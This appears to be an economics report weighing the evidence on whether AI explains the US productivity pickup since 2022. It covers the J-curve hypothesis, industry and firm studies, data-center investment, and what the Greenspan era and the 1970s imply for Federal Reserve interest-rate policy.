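The J-curve can accommodate both weak productivity figures, in its first phase, and strong ones, in its second. Baily and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80 percent of companies using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. This could mean that the companies are still investing, as the J-curve suggests, or that the technology isn't worth much to them. If earnings later rise, someone who believes in the J-curve can say the investment has paid off. Productivity figures alone can't show which explanation is right, because the hypothesis doesn't predict when the second phase will begin. Some economists already see the recent US productivity pickup as the start of that phase.

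The hypothesis can be tested by measuring the hidden investment separately, for example by adding up what firms spend on it. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel developed this approach, and Byrne and colleagues used later data of the same kind, covering training, branding, design, new financial products and the building of organizations. Including this spending lowered their estimate of TFP growth in every period. Over 1978–2014, the reductions lower the level of TFP by about 3 percent, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues' correction raises it by 15.9 percent.

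The two calculations cover different years and kinds of capital, but their results have opposite signs because they depend on how large the hidden investment is and how fast it grows. If the equation above is a fair guide, a gap of 15.9 percent means that unrecorded investment rose by at least 16 percent of recorded output. That is a great deal for statisticians to have missed, though spending records would not include any redesign that employees do alongside their regular work. Economists can also estimate hidden capital by comparing a company's stock market value with its recorded assets. But a high share price may also reflect monopoly profits or investors' optimism, which they could easily mistake for hidden capital during a boom.

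Evidence from individual businesses is more promising, because some adopt a technology earlier than others. In his review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026), Alex Imas draws his main evidence that the J-curve applies to AI from research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues on AI adoption in US manufacturing. According to Imas, they show that the resources firms spend on fitting AI into their work are probably hiding its gains.

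An early fall in productivity at factories that adopt AI would fit the J-curve, but a factory that had bought a useless system would also become less productive. To tell the difference, researchers need to follow the same factories for years. If the J-curve is right, those that spent most on reorganization should do worst at first and best later. Researchers also need to allow for the possibility that struggling factories, or unusually well-run ones, are more likely to adopt AI.

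Managers' and workers' own estimates of their gains are a poor substitute for official figures. In a survey of nearly 750 corporate finance chiefs, Salomé Baslandze and colleagues found that the gains the chiefs perceived from AI were well above those implied by revenue. The researchers think this is probably because the extra output has yet to arrive, but people can also misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

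In their 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI-related hidden investment was having a small but growing effect on measured productivity. That finding predates ChatGPT by four years, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect now, but the same arithmetic still applies. For hidden investment to have lowered measured growth by a percentage point a year from 2023 through 2025, firms would have had to raise the share of the country's output they diverted to AI projects by at least 3 percentage points over that period. Surveys of how employees spend their time could detect a change that large.

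### Recording AI in the national accounts

US accounts count software as investment, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis added research and artistic works in 2013. These categories include much of the cost of developing an AI system. The accounts still leave out most of what a company spends on training its staff and reorganizing its work around AI. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel's approach would count this spending as investment too, which would make the early part of a J-curve visible in official figures. To measure it, statisticians would need to separate the hours that employees spend redesigning their work from the hours they spend doing it, and few companies keep such records.

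Pricing the software that companies write for themselves may be a bigger problem. Companies don't sell this software, so it has no market price to track. The Bureau of Economic Analysis instead uses an index based partly on the prices of packaged software and partly on input costs, mainly programmers' pay. As in the 1990s, the part based on costs doesn't reflect any rise in programmers' productivity. If AI is making programmers more productive every year, this error is growing, which it must be for mismeasurement to explain the missing gains.

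In the extreme case Byrne and colleagues tried, software prices fell an extra 5 points a year, which added about 0.1 points to labor productivity growth. If the effect scales proportionally, the official index would have to miss a fall of about 50 points a year to hide a full point of growth. Software is probably a larger part of the economy now than in 2004–14, so the required error would be somewhat smaller, but still very large.

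Free AI services raise the same questions as free search engines. Under Nakamura and Soloveichik's proposal, a chatbot funded by advertising would count as household consumption, valued at what it costs to run. The time it saves someone planning a vacation would still be outside GDP. Economists including William Nordhaus, Katharine Abraham and Christopher Mackie have called for separate "satellite" accounts for such unpaid activities. These accounts could show how much AI helps people at home while keeping estimates of the value of their free time out of the figures for output per hour of paid work.

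## Whether AI explains the US pickup since 2022

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve hypothesis, argued that hidden investment in AI was starting to produce gains and that these were now visible in US productivity data. In November four Federal Reserve economists concluded that the pickup mostly predated the spread of generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. The two sides disagree more about the cause of the pickup than about its size.

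### The case for AI

Brynjolfsson made the argument in the *Financial Times*, just after the Bureau of Labor Statistics had benchmarked its payroll survey. According to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, the bureau cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, a reduction of 403,000. The economy had added 1.46 million jobs the year before. Yet GDP seemed to have grown at a 3.7 percent rate in the fourth quarter. High output with much less labor is "the hallmark of productivity growth," Brynjolfsson wrote in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?*

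Brynjolfsson calculated that US productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its 1.4 percent average over the previous decade, and inferred that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". Most businesses still used AI minimally, but a few "power users" had automated whole processes and were finishing weeks of work in hours. Brynjolfsson added that confirming a long-term trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

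Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, had doubted that AI was visible in the aggregate data, but in March he came around to Brynjolfsson's view. Imas reports that Furman cited productivity growth of 2.8 percent over one year, 2.5 percent a year over two and 2.2 percent a year over six, which left productivity 2.2 percent above the Congressional Budget Office's January 2020 forecast. Furman also cited the growing number of studies of individual businesses. In one of the best known, customer-support agents at a large software firm resolved about 15 percent more issues an hour with an AI assistant.

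### How the numbers held up

The 3.7 percent figure for GDP was a tracking estimate, a forecast that analysts update as monthly data arrive, and it was much too high. Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* gives the bureau's revised figures: nonfarm business output grew at a 1.5 percent rate in the fourth quarter and hours fell 0.2 percent. For GDP to have grown 3.7 percent, the rest of the economy, about a quarter of the total, would have needed to grow at a rate of more than 10 percent.

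The productivity estimate held up better, since one bad quarter makes little difference to a yearly average. The same release put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.1 percent comparing yearly averages, or 2.5 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025.

The job revision also had only a small effect on measured productivity growth. The missing 403,000 jobs are about a quarter of 1 percent of US payrolls, so with output unchanged, removing them adds about a quarter of a point to productivity growth during 2025. Even that estimate may be too high. The Productivity Institute points out that employers often count unauthorized immigrants in the payroll survey but leave them out of the unemployment insurance records that the bureau uses for its benchmark. If the number of such workers changed in 2024 and 2025, the benchmark could have misstated the growth of hours.

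Furman's one-year figure fell from 2.8 to 2.5 percent when the bureau revised the fourth quarter. The comparison with the budget office's forecast is more informative, because the forecast was made before the pandemic and nearly three years before ChatGPT. After six years, productivity was 2.2 percent above the forecast, a gain of less than 0.4 percentage points a year over what was expected. The forecasters had therefore expected productivity to grow about 1.8 percent a year, so they had already anticipated some of the improvement over the 1.5 percent annual growth of 2007–19.

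By November Furman still believed that AI was raising productivity, but only slightly. He wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) that one could see signs of it by squinting, "but they are debatable and not large". Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026. Growth had neither faded, as a purely cyclical explanation would predict, nor accelerated further, as one might expect early in a harvest phase.

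### The case against

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Fed economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged AI's effects on aggregate productivity growth to be small so far. They found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, but they think it likely that the technology will have large and lasting effects on productivity. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026.

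That July, Philip Luck offered a rival explanation in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He argues that firms kept too many workers through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return sooner than it did, and have been reducing the excess since. If this reversal of labor hoarding explains the pickup, the productivity gains would stop once the surplus was gone.

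Luck supports this with growth accounting. Compared with 2013–19, labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025, while output grew about as fast. Capital input also grew more slowly, which would be odd if firms were investing heavily to save labor. Luck finds that the slowdown in labor input can account for the whole pickup in TFP, leaving a slightly negative contribution from technology.

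The arithmetic is right, but it can't identify the cause. If labor earns 60 percent of income and labor input grows 1.3 percentage points more slowly with no loss of output, measured TFP growth rises by 0.6 × 1.3, or about 0.8 points, regardless of why firms needed fewer hours. The result would be the same whether idle workers left the payroll or software took over part of the work. Luck acknowledges that the hours data alone are consistent with either explanation.

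The second piece of evidence is the San Francisco Fed's series for TFP adjusted for utilization. It grew only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent. This is a serious problem for the claim that the headline figure reflects a technology boom. But the figure covers only one year, and the adjustment could easily be off by several tenths of a point. Luck also treats this evidence as independent of the hoarding argument, but it is not entirely independent. When a firm lets surplus staff go and the rest get busier, their effort per hour rises, and the utilization adjustment is meant to remove such changes in effort.

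Official TFP figures, which include no such adjustment, are not very encouraging either. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output grew 2.6 percent, capital input 2.7 percent and labor input (hours adjusted for skills) 1.1 percent, leaving 0.8 percent for TFP. That was down from 1.5 percent in 2024, though above the 2007–19 average of 0.6 percent. By a rough calculation from these numbers, capital deepening contributed about 0.8 points to the year's labor productivity growth and workers' skills about 0.4 points. TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, as more firms were adopting AI.

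### When the pickup began

Timing is the best argument against AI as the original cause. Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a Washington think tank, puts productivity growth at about 2.2 percent a year from mid-2022 on. ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November 2022, and investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Syverson notes that the pickup coincides with a rise in business formation and job switching that began during the pandemic.

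AI adoption also seems to have been too low in 2023 to explain that year's faster productivity growth. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The share using it to produce goods or services was 10 percent in October 2025, after rising 2.3 points in the year to October 2024 and 4.0 points in the next, so it was under 4 percent in October 2023. Productivity grew 2.1 percent in 2023, about 0.6 points faster than in 2007–19. If the firms using AI were of average size, each would have needed a productivity gain of about 16 percent in one year to account for the difference. Employees also used chatbots without their managers knowing, and larger firms adopted AI sooner. Both facts lower the gain required, but it's hard to see them lowering it enough for AI to explain the difference.

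The pickup may have continued for a different reason than it started. A burst of new businesses might have raised growth in 2023, with AI sustaining it after that effect faded, and the annual figures would look much as they do. Syverson thinks AI could well be contributing by now, and becomes a more plausible explanation the longer fast growth continues.

### Fewer hours or more output

Luck groups the recent pickup with those that followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, when productivity rose because hours fell faster than output. In 1995–2000, by contrast, productivity rose as output grew about 5 percent a year, well above its norm of 3 percent. The recent pickup also differs from the quiet years before the internet boom, 1987–95, when hours were still rising.

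Luck's description is broadly right, though "falling hours" is a little strong for the latest data. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose 2.6 percent and hours rose 0.2 percent, so almost all the growth in output came from output per hour.

It is harder to tell whether flat hours are evidence against technology as the cause. Hours also fell during the productivity surge of 2001–04, which was only partly cyclical. An aging population and less immigration would slow growth in hours even if every firm wanted to hire, so a technology boom as strong as the one in the 1990s would produce less growth in output.

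The level of productivity also weakens the case for labor hoarding as the main cause, though it doesn't strengthen the case for AI. Hoarding workers holds output per hour below its trend, and letting them go brings it back. But even after falling in 2022, output per hour was about where steady growth of 1.5 percent a year since 2019 would have put it. By the third quarter of 2026 it was about 5 percent above that path. Releasing surplus staff can't explain a rise above trend unless something else, such as a lasting shift toward better-paid jobs, had raised the 2022 figure and hidden the surplus.

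### Did the industries that use AI speed up?

If AI were driving the pickup, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use AI most. Several groups of economists have checked, and their answers seem to conflict because they compared different things.

A February 2026 bulletin from the Kansas City Fed has the result most favorable to the AI explanation. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in US industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. The relationship was statistically significant, though it explained only about a fifth of the variation. But industries with high adoption, such as information and professional services, may have been growing faster all along. The bulletin therefore also compared AI adoption with the change since the 2010s in each industry's contribution to national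 productivity growth, and adoption explained less than 3 percent of the variation in that change.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work it could affect. Productivity seemed to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time, as one would expect if the Kansas City result mostly reflected long-standing differences between industries.

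Luck tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None predicted which industries had sped up by 2024 or which had cut back on labor since 2022.

| Analysis | Latest data | What it compared with AI use or exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City Fed | Mid-2025 | Productivity growth | Positive and significant |
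| Kansas City Fed | Mid-2025 | Change in contribution to national growth | Almost no relationship |
| Economic Innovation Group | 2025 | Change in contribution to national growth | Positive, not significant |
| CSIS | 2024 | Change in productivity growth | None for six measures |

Syverson's result depends heavily on retailing, where productivity growth accelerated sharply although few firms reported using AI. Without retailing, the correlation with AI adoption more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson acknowledges that leaving it out is risky, and the risk is high because there are so few sectors. Retailers also led the 1990s boom by reorganizing around older technology, and something similar could be happening again.

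In Luck's analysis, one measure did predict which industries cut back on labor, namely how many surplus workers they had kept through 2021. It remained a strong predictor alongside each AI measure. But this result concerns hours rather than productivity, and part of it may come from measurement error. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would seem to have kept surplus workers that year and shed them afterward.

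The newest industry figures give little support to AI as the explanation for the pickup. On November 20 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. The previous release, the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), showed increases in 13 of 21 industries in 2024, led by retailing and agriculture. The comparison is rough, because the lists of industries differ and a count gives a small industry as much weight as a large one. But a technology spreading through the economy should produce gains in more industries over time, and the share of industries with gains fell.

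In wholesale trade, output grew 3.1 percent in 2025 while hours fell 1.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Soto and colleagues put both wholesaling and retailing in their middle group for AI exposure. The earlier total factor productivity (TFP) release offers stronger support for an AI explanation. TFP contributed 0.3 percentage points a year more to private business output in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, and 0.2 of those points came from professional and technical services, where AI adoption is among the highest. However, businesses had little access to generative AI in the first three of those five years.

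AI's benefits may spread well beyond the industries that report using it, for example when a retailer buys cheaper software from a supplier whose programmers use AI. All these comparisons would miss any gain that went equally to industries that report using AI and those that don't.

### What data centers add

AI can also raise measured output before it helps customers, because building data centers counts as output. A typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Roughly two-thirds of that goes to computing equipment and the rest to buildings, land and power.

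GDP excludes imports, so a company that spends $100 on servers raises GDP by only $10 if $90 goes to foreign suppliers. Construction adds more to GDP per dollar because most of the work happens in the United States. Furman assumes that about 90 percent of computers and 80 percent of communications equipment are imported, but only 10 percent of construction. If those shares applied to the $8.2 billion campus, with all its equipment counted as computers and the rest as construction, about $3 billion would count toward American GDP.

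US spending on data centers and their equipment had reached about 2.5 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, 1.3 percentage points above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that about three-quarters of this extra spending went to imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP. A simulation with the Fed's main economic model, which also accounts for higher interest rates and their effect on housing and other investment, likewise shows GDP about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the buildout. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the total to about 0.6 percent, because households spend more as their wealth rises.

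Quarterly growth rates can be misleading about AI's contribution. Soto and colleagues added up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers to GDP growth, then subtracted an estimate for imported equipment. The net contribution varied a lot from quarter to quarter because imports sometimes surged. They also had to guess what to include, since the national accounts have no separate line for AI and an imported computer may end up in an ordinary office.

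More output raises productivity only if hours rise by less. If all of the extra 0.3 percent of GDP came from nonfarm businesses and nobody worked an extra hour, output per hour would be about 0.4 percent higher, or less than 0.2 points a year over the nine quarters since the surge began in mid-2024. In Furman's simulation, unemployment also falls by about 0.1 points, so hours probably rose and the true effect would be smaller. Construction therefore explains little of the pickup, and none of it before 2024.

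Finished data centers could add somewhat more to productivity growth, because they produce a lot of output with few workers. Extra spending that rose steadily to 1.3 percent of GDP over nine quarters would buy equipment and buildings worth about 1.5 percent of a year's GDP. If each $100 of this had to earn $30 a year to cover obsolescence and a normal return, it would produce about 0.4 percent of GDP, or roughly another quarter-point a year of productivity growth. This estimate is generous because new equipment often waits for power and starts losing value at once.

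Some of this output could appear even if AI were no use to the businesses buying it. When an AI company rents computing power to develop a model, the national accounts treat much of the cost as investment in software or research and count it as output immediately. Growth accounting helps separate this output from gains among users because it attributes the data centers' output to capital deepening. A year of strong labor productivity growth and weak TFP growth, such as 2025, is therefore more consistent with a buildout than with widespread gains among AI's customers.

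### What firms report

Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and coauthors surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to Imas's summary of the results, about 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

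Salomé Baslandze and coauthors got more positive results from American finance chiefs. They estimated from revenue, rather than from the chiefs' more optimistic impressions, that AI raised labor productivity in 2025 by about 0.8 percent in finance and high-skill services and by about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The finance chiefs expected these gains to roughly double in 2026.

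The two surveys can be reconciled. If four-fifths of firms gained nothing and the rest gained 2.5 percent, the average gain would be 0.5 percent, which would be most of the 0.6 points by which productivity growth in 2025 exceeded its 2007–19 rate. But revenue is a poor measure of the whole economy's gain, because a firm that uses AI to win customers from a competitor raises its own revenue per worker and lowers the competitor's. According to Baslandze and coauthors, the improvements came mainly from new products and from reaching customers more effectively.

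Other methods give smaller estimates. A study of 12,000 European firms by Iñaki Aldasoro and coauthors estimated that adopting AI raised a firm's labor productivity by 4 percent. The share of American firms using AI in production rose by 6.3 percentage points in the two years to October 2025, so the same effect would add 0.04 × 6.3, or about 0.25 percent, to national productivity over two years. Giving large firms more weight would raise this estimate. The St. Louis Fed used workers' own estimates of the time they saved to calculate that generative AI might have raised productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. People tend to overestimate such savings, and they don't always use the time to produce more.

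Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided the problem of self-reported gains by using Danish administrative records for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no effect on earnings, wages or recorded hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. This is good evidence against a large change in pay or working time, but weaker evidence about productivity, because employers may keep the gains or workers may do better work in the same hours for the same pay. Even if workers received the full benefit, a gain of half a percentage point a year would have been too small to detect.

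Together, the firm studies make it plausible that AI added a few tenths of a percentage point to productivity growth in 2025. That would be a meaningful share of the pickup since 2022, but much less than all of it. It is compatible with Furman's November view and with the Fed economists' finding that the effects were small.

### Gains since 2024

Most of this evidence is old, given how quickly AI changes. Luck's industry data end in 2024 and the Kansas City Fed's in mid-2025. The Danish study covers the first two years of ChatGPT, when most people used it to draft text or answer questions. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, spread later. Imas wrote in March 2026 that it was too early for tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to affect the aggregate numbers.

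MIT FutureTech research on the S&P 500, cited by the Productivity Institute, suggests that AI use still had much room to grow. In 2025, half of the technology companies in the index had integrated AI deeply into their business processes, but fewer than 6 percent of the others had. By late April 2026, almost 20 percent of all US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in some business function. The Bureau had asked a narrower question before November 2025.

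National productivity grew 2.4 percent over the latest four quarters, about the same as the average for 2023–25. That rules out a very large effect from agents so far, but not a moderate one. If agents had added half a point to growth while the contribution from the recovery since 2022 fell by the same amount, the total would not have changed. Half a point is also well within the usual revision to a four-quarter figure. Industry data would be more revealing, particularly if they showed productivity growing faster in programming, finance and professional services than it did before 2023. The bureau published its industry TFP figures for 2024 in December 2025 and those for 2025 in November 2026, so on the same schedule the 2026 figures will arrive in late 2027.

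## Setting interest rates on an early productivity reading

The Federal Reserve has to set interest rates before it learns, in late 2027, which industries became more productive in 2026. Its Federal Open Market Committee meets eight times a year to choose a target for the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. If the committee mistakes a short burst of productivity for an acceleration, it may keep rates too low and let inflation rise. If it misses a real acceleration, it may raise rates unnecessarily and put people out of work.

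### Why a productivity boom can call for lower or higher rates

Productivity affects inflation partly through unit labor costs, which are what firms pay workers for each unit of output:

growth of unit labor costs ≈ growth of hourly pay − growth of labor productivity.

In 1998, hourly pay at American nonfinancial corporations rose 4 percent and productivity rose 3.8 percent. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) reports that unit labor costs therefore rose only 0.2 percent. Firms whose costs are barely rising have less reason to raise prices.

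Faster productivity growth slows the growth of unit labor costs only temporarily, because pay eventually catches up. Suppose pay grows 3.5 percent a year and productivity growth rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. Growth in unit labor costs falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, but returns to 2 percent once pay grows 4.5 percent a year. Catching up can take years. In February 1998 Fed economists told Greenspan that productivity barely helped explain changes in pay, and that the first gains tended to go to profits.

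Productivity also affects inflation through spending. People who expect higher incomes spend some of the money before they earn it, and firms that expect higher returns invest more. To keep this extra demand from raising inflation, the central bank may need a higher interest rate. Economists call the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps output at its potential the natural rate of interest. In a simple textbook model,

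natural rate = ρ + σ × expected growth of consumption per person,

where ρ measures people's impatience and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption. If σ is 1, expecting one more point of growth a year raises the natural rate by one point. The link is much looser in real economies.

Higher productivity lowers costs but also adds demand, and which effect is stronger depends partly on how long people expect the gains to last, as St. Louis Fed president Musalem explained in May 2026. If productivity jumps and people expect it to slip back, the natural rate falls and the central bank can cut its own rate. If they expect faster growth to continue, the extra demand can outweigh the savings on costs, and the central bank may have to raise its rate. Good evidence of a lasting acceleration can therefore be an argument against low interest rates.

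### Greenspan's doubts about the data, 1992–98

Greenspan began to suspect an acceleration in 1992, about three years before the boom began. The committee's transcripts, which Anderson and Kliesen quote at length, show that the staff disagreed. In August 1992 David Stockton, a senior Fed economist, put the productivity trend at about 1 percent. He warned that productivity always looks good early in a recovery, and that many people had overestimated the trend for this reason in the early 1980s.

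In December Greenspan offered the committee two explanations for the strong recent figures. Firms might be using their existing staff and equipment more efficiently, which would stop raising productivity once they reached their limit. Or the long-run trend might have risen because businesses finally had the software to make use of their computers. His evidence for the second explanation included a breakfast with manufacturing executives and the share price of Microsoft. By March 1993 he suspected the improvement was "basically real."

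The staff were closer to right in this first disagreement. At the August 1993 meeting, Governor Wayne Angell complained that business productivity had fallen for two quarters in a row, even though manufacturing productivity was growing 4.5 to 5 percent. Greenspan replied the next month that something must be wrong with the data, because unemployment was falling and working hours were rising. But even today's revised figures show slow growth in the early 1990s, and the 1992 pickup was one of the false signs of acceleration that trend-estimating methods also flagged.

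By December 1995 Greenspan had a fuller theory, which drew on work by the economic historian Paul David. He thought businesses were slowly reorganizing around computers, as factories once had around electric motors. He told the committee that the productivity data were "lousy" and that nobody could be sure of his hypothesis for five to ten years.

Alan Greenspan's case rested partly on profits and prices. Suppose hourly pay rises 3.5 percent in a year and prices rise 2 percent. If productivity grows only 1 percent, unit labor costs rise 2.5 percent, faster than prices, and profit margins shrink unless other costs fall. Without such a fall, margins can widen only if productivity grows more than 1.5 percent. In the mid-1990s, firms reported strong profits and little power to raise prices, which was hard to reconcile with official productivity growth of about 1 percent.

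Greenspan also distrusted the figures for services, which showed no productivity gain in 20 years. In 1996 he asked Fed economists Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman to examine productivity by sector. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen about half a percent a year for two decades, a result few people believed. Sales in dollars were probably about right, so the price indexes had probably overstated inflation. Greenspan later called this study his key research evidence against raising rates.

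Most of Greenspan's colleagues remained unconvinced. Unemployment had fallen to just over 5 percent, and in the staff's economic model, low unemployment would make pay rise faster than productivity and firms would pass the cost on to customers. Some officials wanted to raise rates at once. But the committee left its rate at 5.25 percent in September 1996, raised it once, by a quarter point, in March 1997, and then held it there until the fall of 1998. Consumer price inflation fell from above 3 percent in late 1996 to 1.7 percent at the end of 1997, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy*.

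Officials were still arguing about productivity in 1998. Governor Susan Phillips doubted that it could offset rising pay for long. In March the staff forecast implied that productivity was falling at a 2.2 percent annual rate, and Governor Laurence Meyer worried that a slowdown would drive up labor costs. In May the staff raised its estimate of the trend, but only to 1.5 percent. Greenspan said at the same meeting that productivity growth had risen from 2.7 to 3.2 percent over the previous two years. His figures excluded noncorporate businesses, whose data he considered unreliable and whose productivity looked weakest.

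### The rate rises of 1999 and 2000

The committee cut its rate to 4.75 percent in the fall of 1998. Musalem points out that the cuts were a response to financial crises in Asia and Russia and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, not to faster productivity growth. The committee raised the rate to 6.5 percent between June 1999 and May 2000. The first three increases, of a quarter point each, only reversed the 1998 cuts.

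Productivity had not disappointed. The committee raised rates just as the evidence for the boom was becoming stronger.

In June 1998, Greenspan described how faster productivity growth had raised expected company earnings and therefore share prices, which made households feel richer and spend more. At first he called this a "virtuous circle" because productivity growth was also holding prices down, but the extra spending could arrive before the extra output.

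Donald Kohn, then the Fed's director of monetary affairs, showed the committee a simulation in which productivity growth rose by one percentage point in 1999 and stayed higher for a decade. Investment and consumption jumped, while supply increased only gradually. Inflation fell at first but picked up again if unemployment stayed at its new, lower level. Preventing this required higher real interest rates. Meyer and Al Broaddus, the president of the Richmond Fed, made similar arguments.

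Greenspan's committee used the same boom first as a reason to wait and later as a reason to raise rates. The two positions are compatible if the productivity gains surprised people in 1996 but people had come to expect more by 1999. Anderson and Kliesen are more critical, noting that much of the argument depended on consumer and business sentiment but that the transcripts contain no model of it. They also find it hard to reject the possibility that the committee was responding to productivity case by case.

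It is difficult to judge whether the increases went too far. Unemployment was about 4 percent and inflation was rising, but a recession began in March 2001, after technology shares had collapsed. The committee had correctly recognized the productivity boom but could not know how much of the accompanying spending would last.

### How good Greenspan's reasoning was

Greenspan's admirers credit him with rightly trusting his judgment over bad statistics. CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, written the week he died, correctly argues that economic data look backward and can miss changes in how businesses produce things. But Greenspan relied on the same argument in 1993, when productivity growth was still slow.

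The economist Dean Baker objects that the usual story makes no sense. If the official figures understated productivity growth, they also understated output growth. Suppose they show output growing 3 percent, hours 2 percent and productivity 1 percent, and the labor force can supply only 1 percent more hours each year in the long run. Potential output then grows 2 percent, and actual output is growing a percentage point too fast. Now suppose statisticians have overstated inflation by a point. True output growth is 4 percent, productivity growth is 2 percent and potential output grows 3 percent, so output is still growing a point too fast.

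Baker argues that the real dispute was over how low unemployment could go before inflation sped up. In the mid-1990s, economists widely put this limit, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment (NAIRU), at 6 percent. Unemployment fell below 5 percent in 1997 and inflation kept falling, so the 6 percent estimate was either too high or outdated.

The arithmetic is right, but productivity could still have affected how low unemployment could go. If output per hour grows faster while workers keep asking for the raises they are used to, unit labor costs grow more slowly, and unemployment can stay lower for a while without pushing up inflation. This works only if productivity has actually accelerated. Correcting a 20-year-old error in the data would not make lower unemployment any less inflationary, because firms and workers had experienced the true growth rate all along.

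The study of services suggested that official figures had been too low for decades, but not that anything had changed around 1995, so it supported Greenspan's decision less than he thought. The evidence from profits and prices was more relevant, because a recent acceleration in productivity would help explain why margins held up as the labor market tightened.

But other factors also affected profits and prices. Fed staff cited cheap imports as well as productivity. Musalem adds smaller budget deficits, globalization, lower military spending after the Cold War, and an Asian recession that reduced commodity prices. The Atlantic Council also credits China's integration into world trade, but China joined the World Trade Organization only in late 2001, so this can't explain much of the fall in inflation in 1996 and 1997.

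Greenspan was right that productivity was accelerating, and later revisions confirmed that the early figures for 1996 had been much too low. Some of his reasons were poor, and he had some luck with inflation. But he risked little if he was wrong. The committee kept its rate above 5 percent while underlying consumer price inflation fell from about 3 percent toward 2 percent, so the inflation-adjusted rate was above 3 percent. If inflation had picked up, the committee could have raised rates from an already fairly high level.

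### The opposite mistake in the 1970s

In the 1970s policymakers took years to recognize that productivity growth had slowed. Athanasios Orphanides, an economist who worked at the Fed, later reconstructed what officials had believed and found that they had greatly overestimated potential output, so they thought the economy had much more room to grow than it did.

A standard formula for setting interest rates, the Taylor rule, shows how such a mistake affects policy:

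interest rate = natural rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap.

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its potential, and it is negative when the economy has room to grow. Suppose productivity is growing 1.5 percent a year but officials assume 2.5 percent. After five years they overestimate potential output by about 5 percent. A rule that lowers the interest rate by half a point for each point the output gap falls then gives a rate 2.5 points too low, even though officials measure inflation and output correctly.

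Officials who overestimate growth may also overestimate the natural rate of interest, which would make their interest rate too high. If σ is 1 in the textbook model, this error is about one percentage point. It stays constant while the error in potential output grows, so the two errors cancel out after two years, and the recommended rate is too low from then on.

Orphanides argued that interest rates in the 1970s were not far from those a reasonable rule would have produced, given what officials believed. If so, bad estimates caused much of the decade's inflation, and better intentions alone would not have prevented it. But the estimates were not the only problem. Musalem notes that officials also blamed inflation on oil prices and other causes outside the Fed's control, and Oval Office recordings show that President Nixon pressed Fed chair Arthur Burns to keep policy loose.

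Baker's objection doesn't apply here, because officials mainly misjudged potential output rather than actual output. The consequences were also much worse than those of an unnecessary quarter-point rise. The public stopped trusting the Fed to control inflation, and regaining that trust took very high interest rates and a severe recession.

### Warsh, Goolsbee and the AI boom

Before becoming Fed chair in May 2026, Kevin Warsh argued that AI would let the economy grow without inflation, so the Fed could keep rates low, as Greenspan had. This was a change of position. The Roosevelt Institute's *What Kevin Warsh Should Consider If He Wants to Lower Interest Rates* describes him as previously too worried about inflation.

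Greenspan's example supports delaying rate increases more than it supports cutting rates. MNI's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates* points out that officials in the 1990s debated whether to delay increases, not whether productivity justified cuts. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics makes the same point in *Trump’s Fed chair pick argues there’s one key reason to lower rates* (2026).

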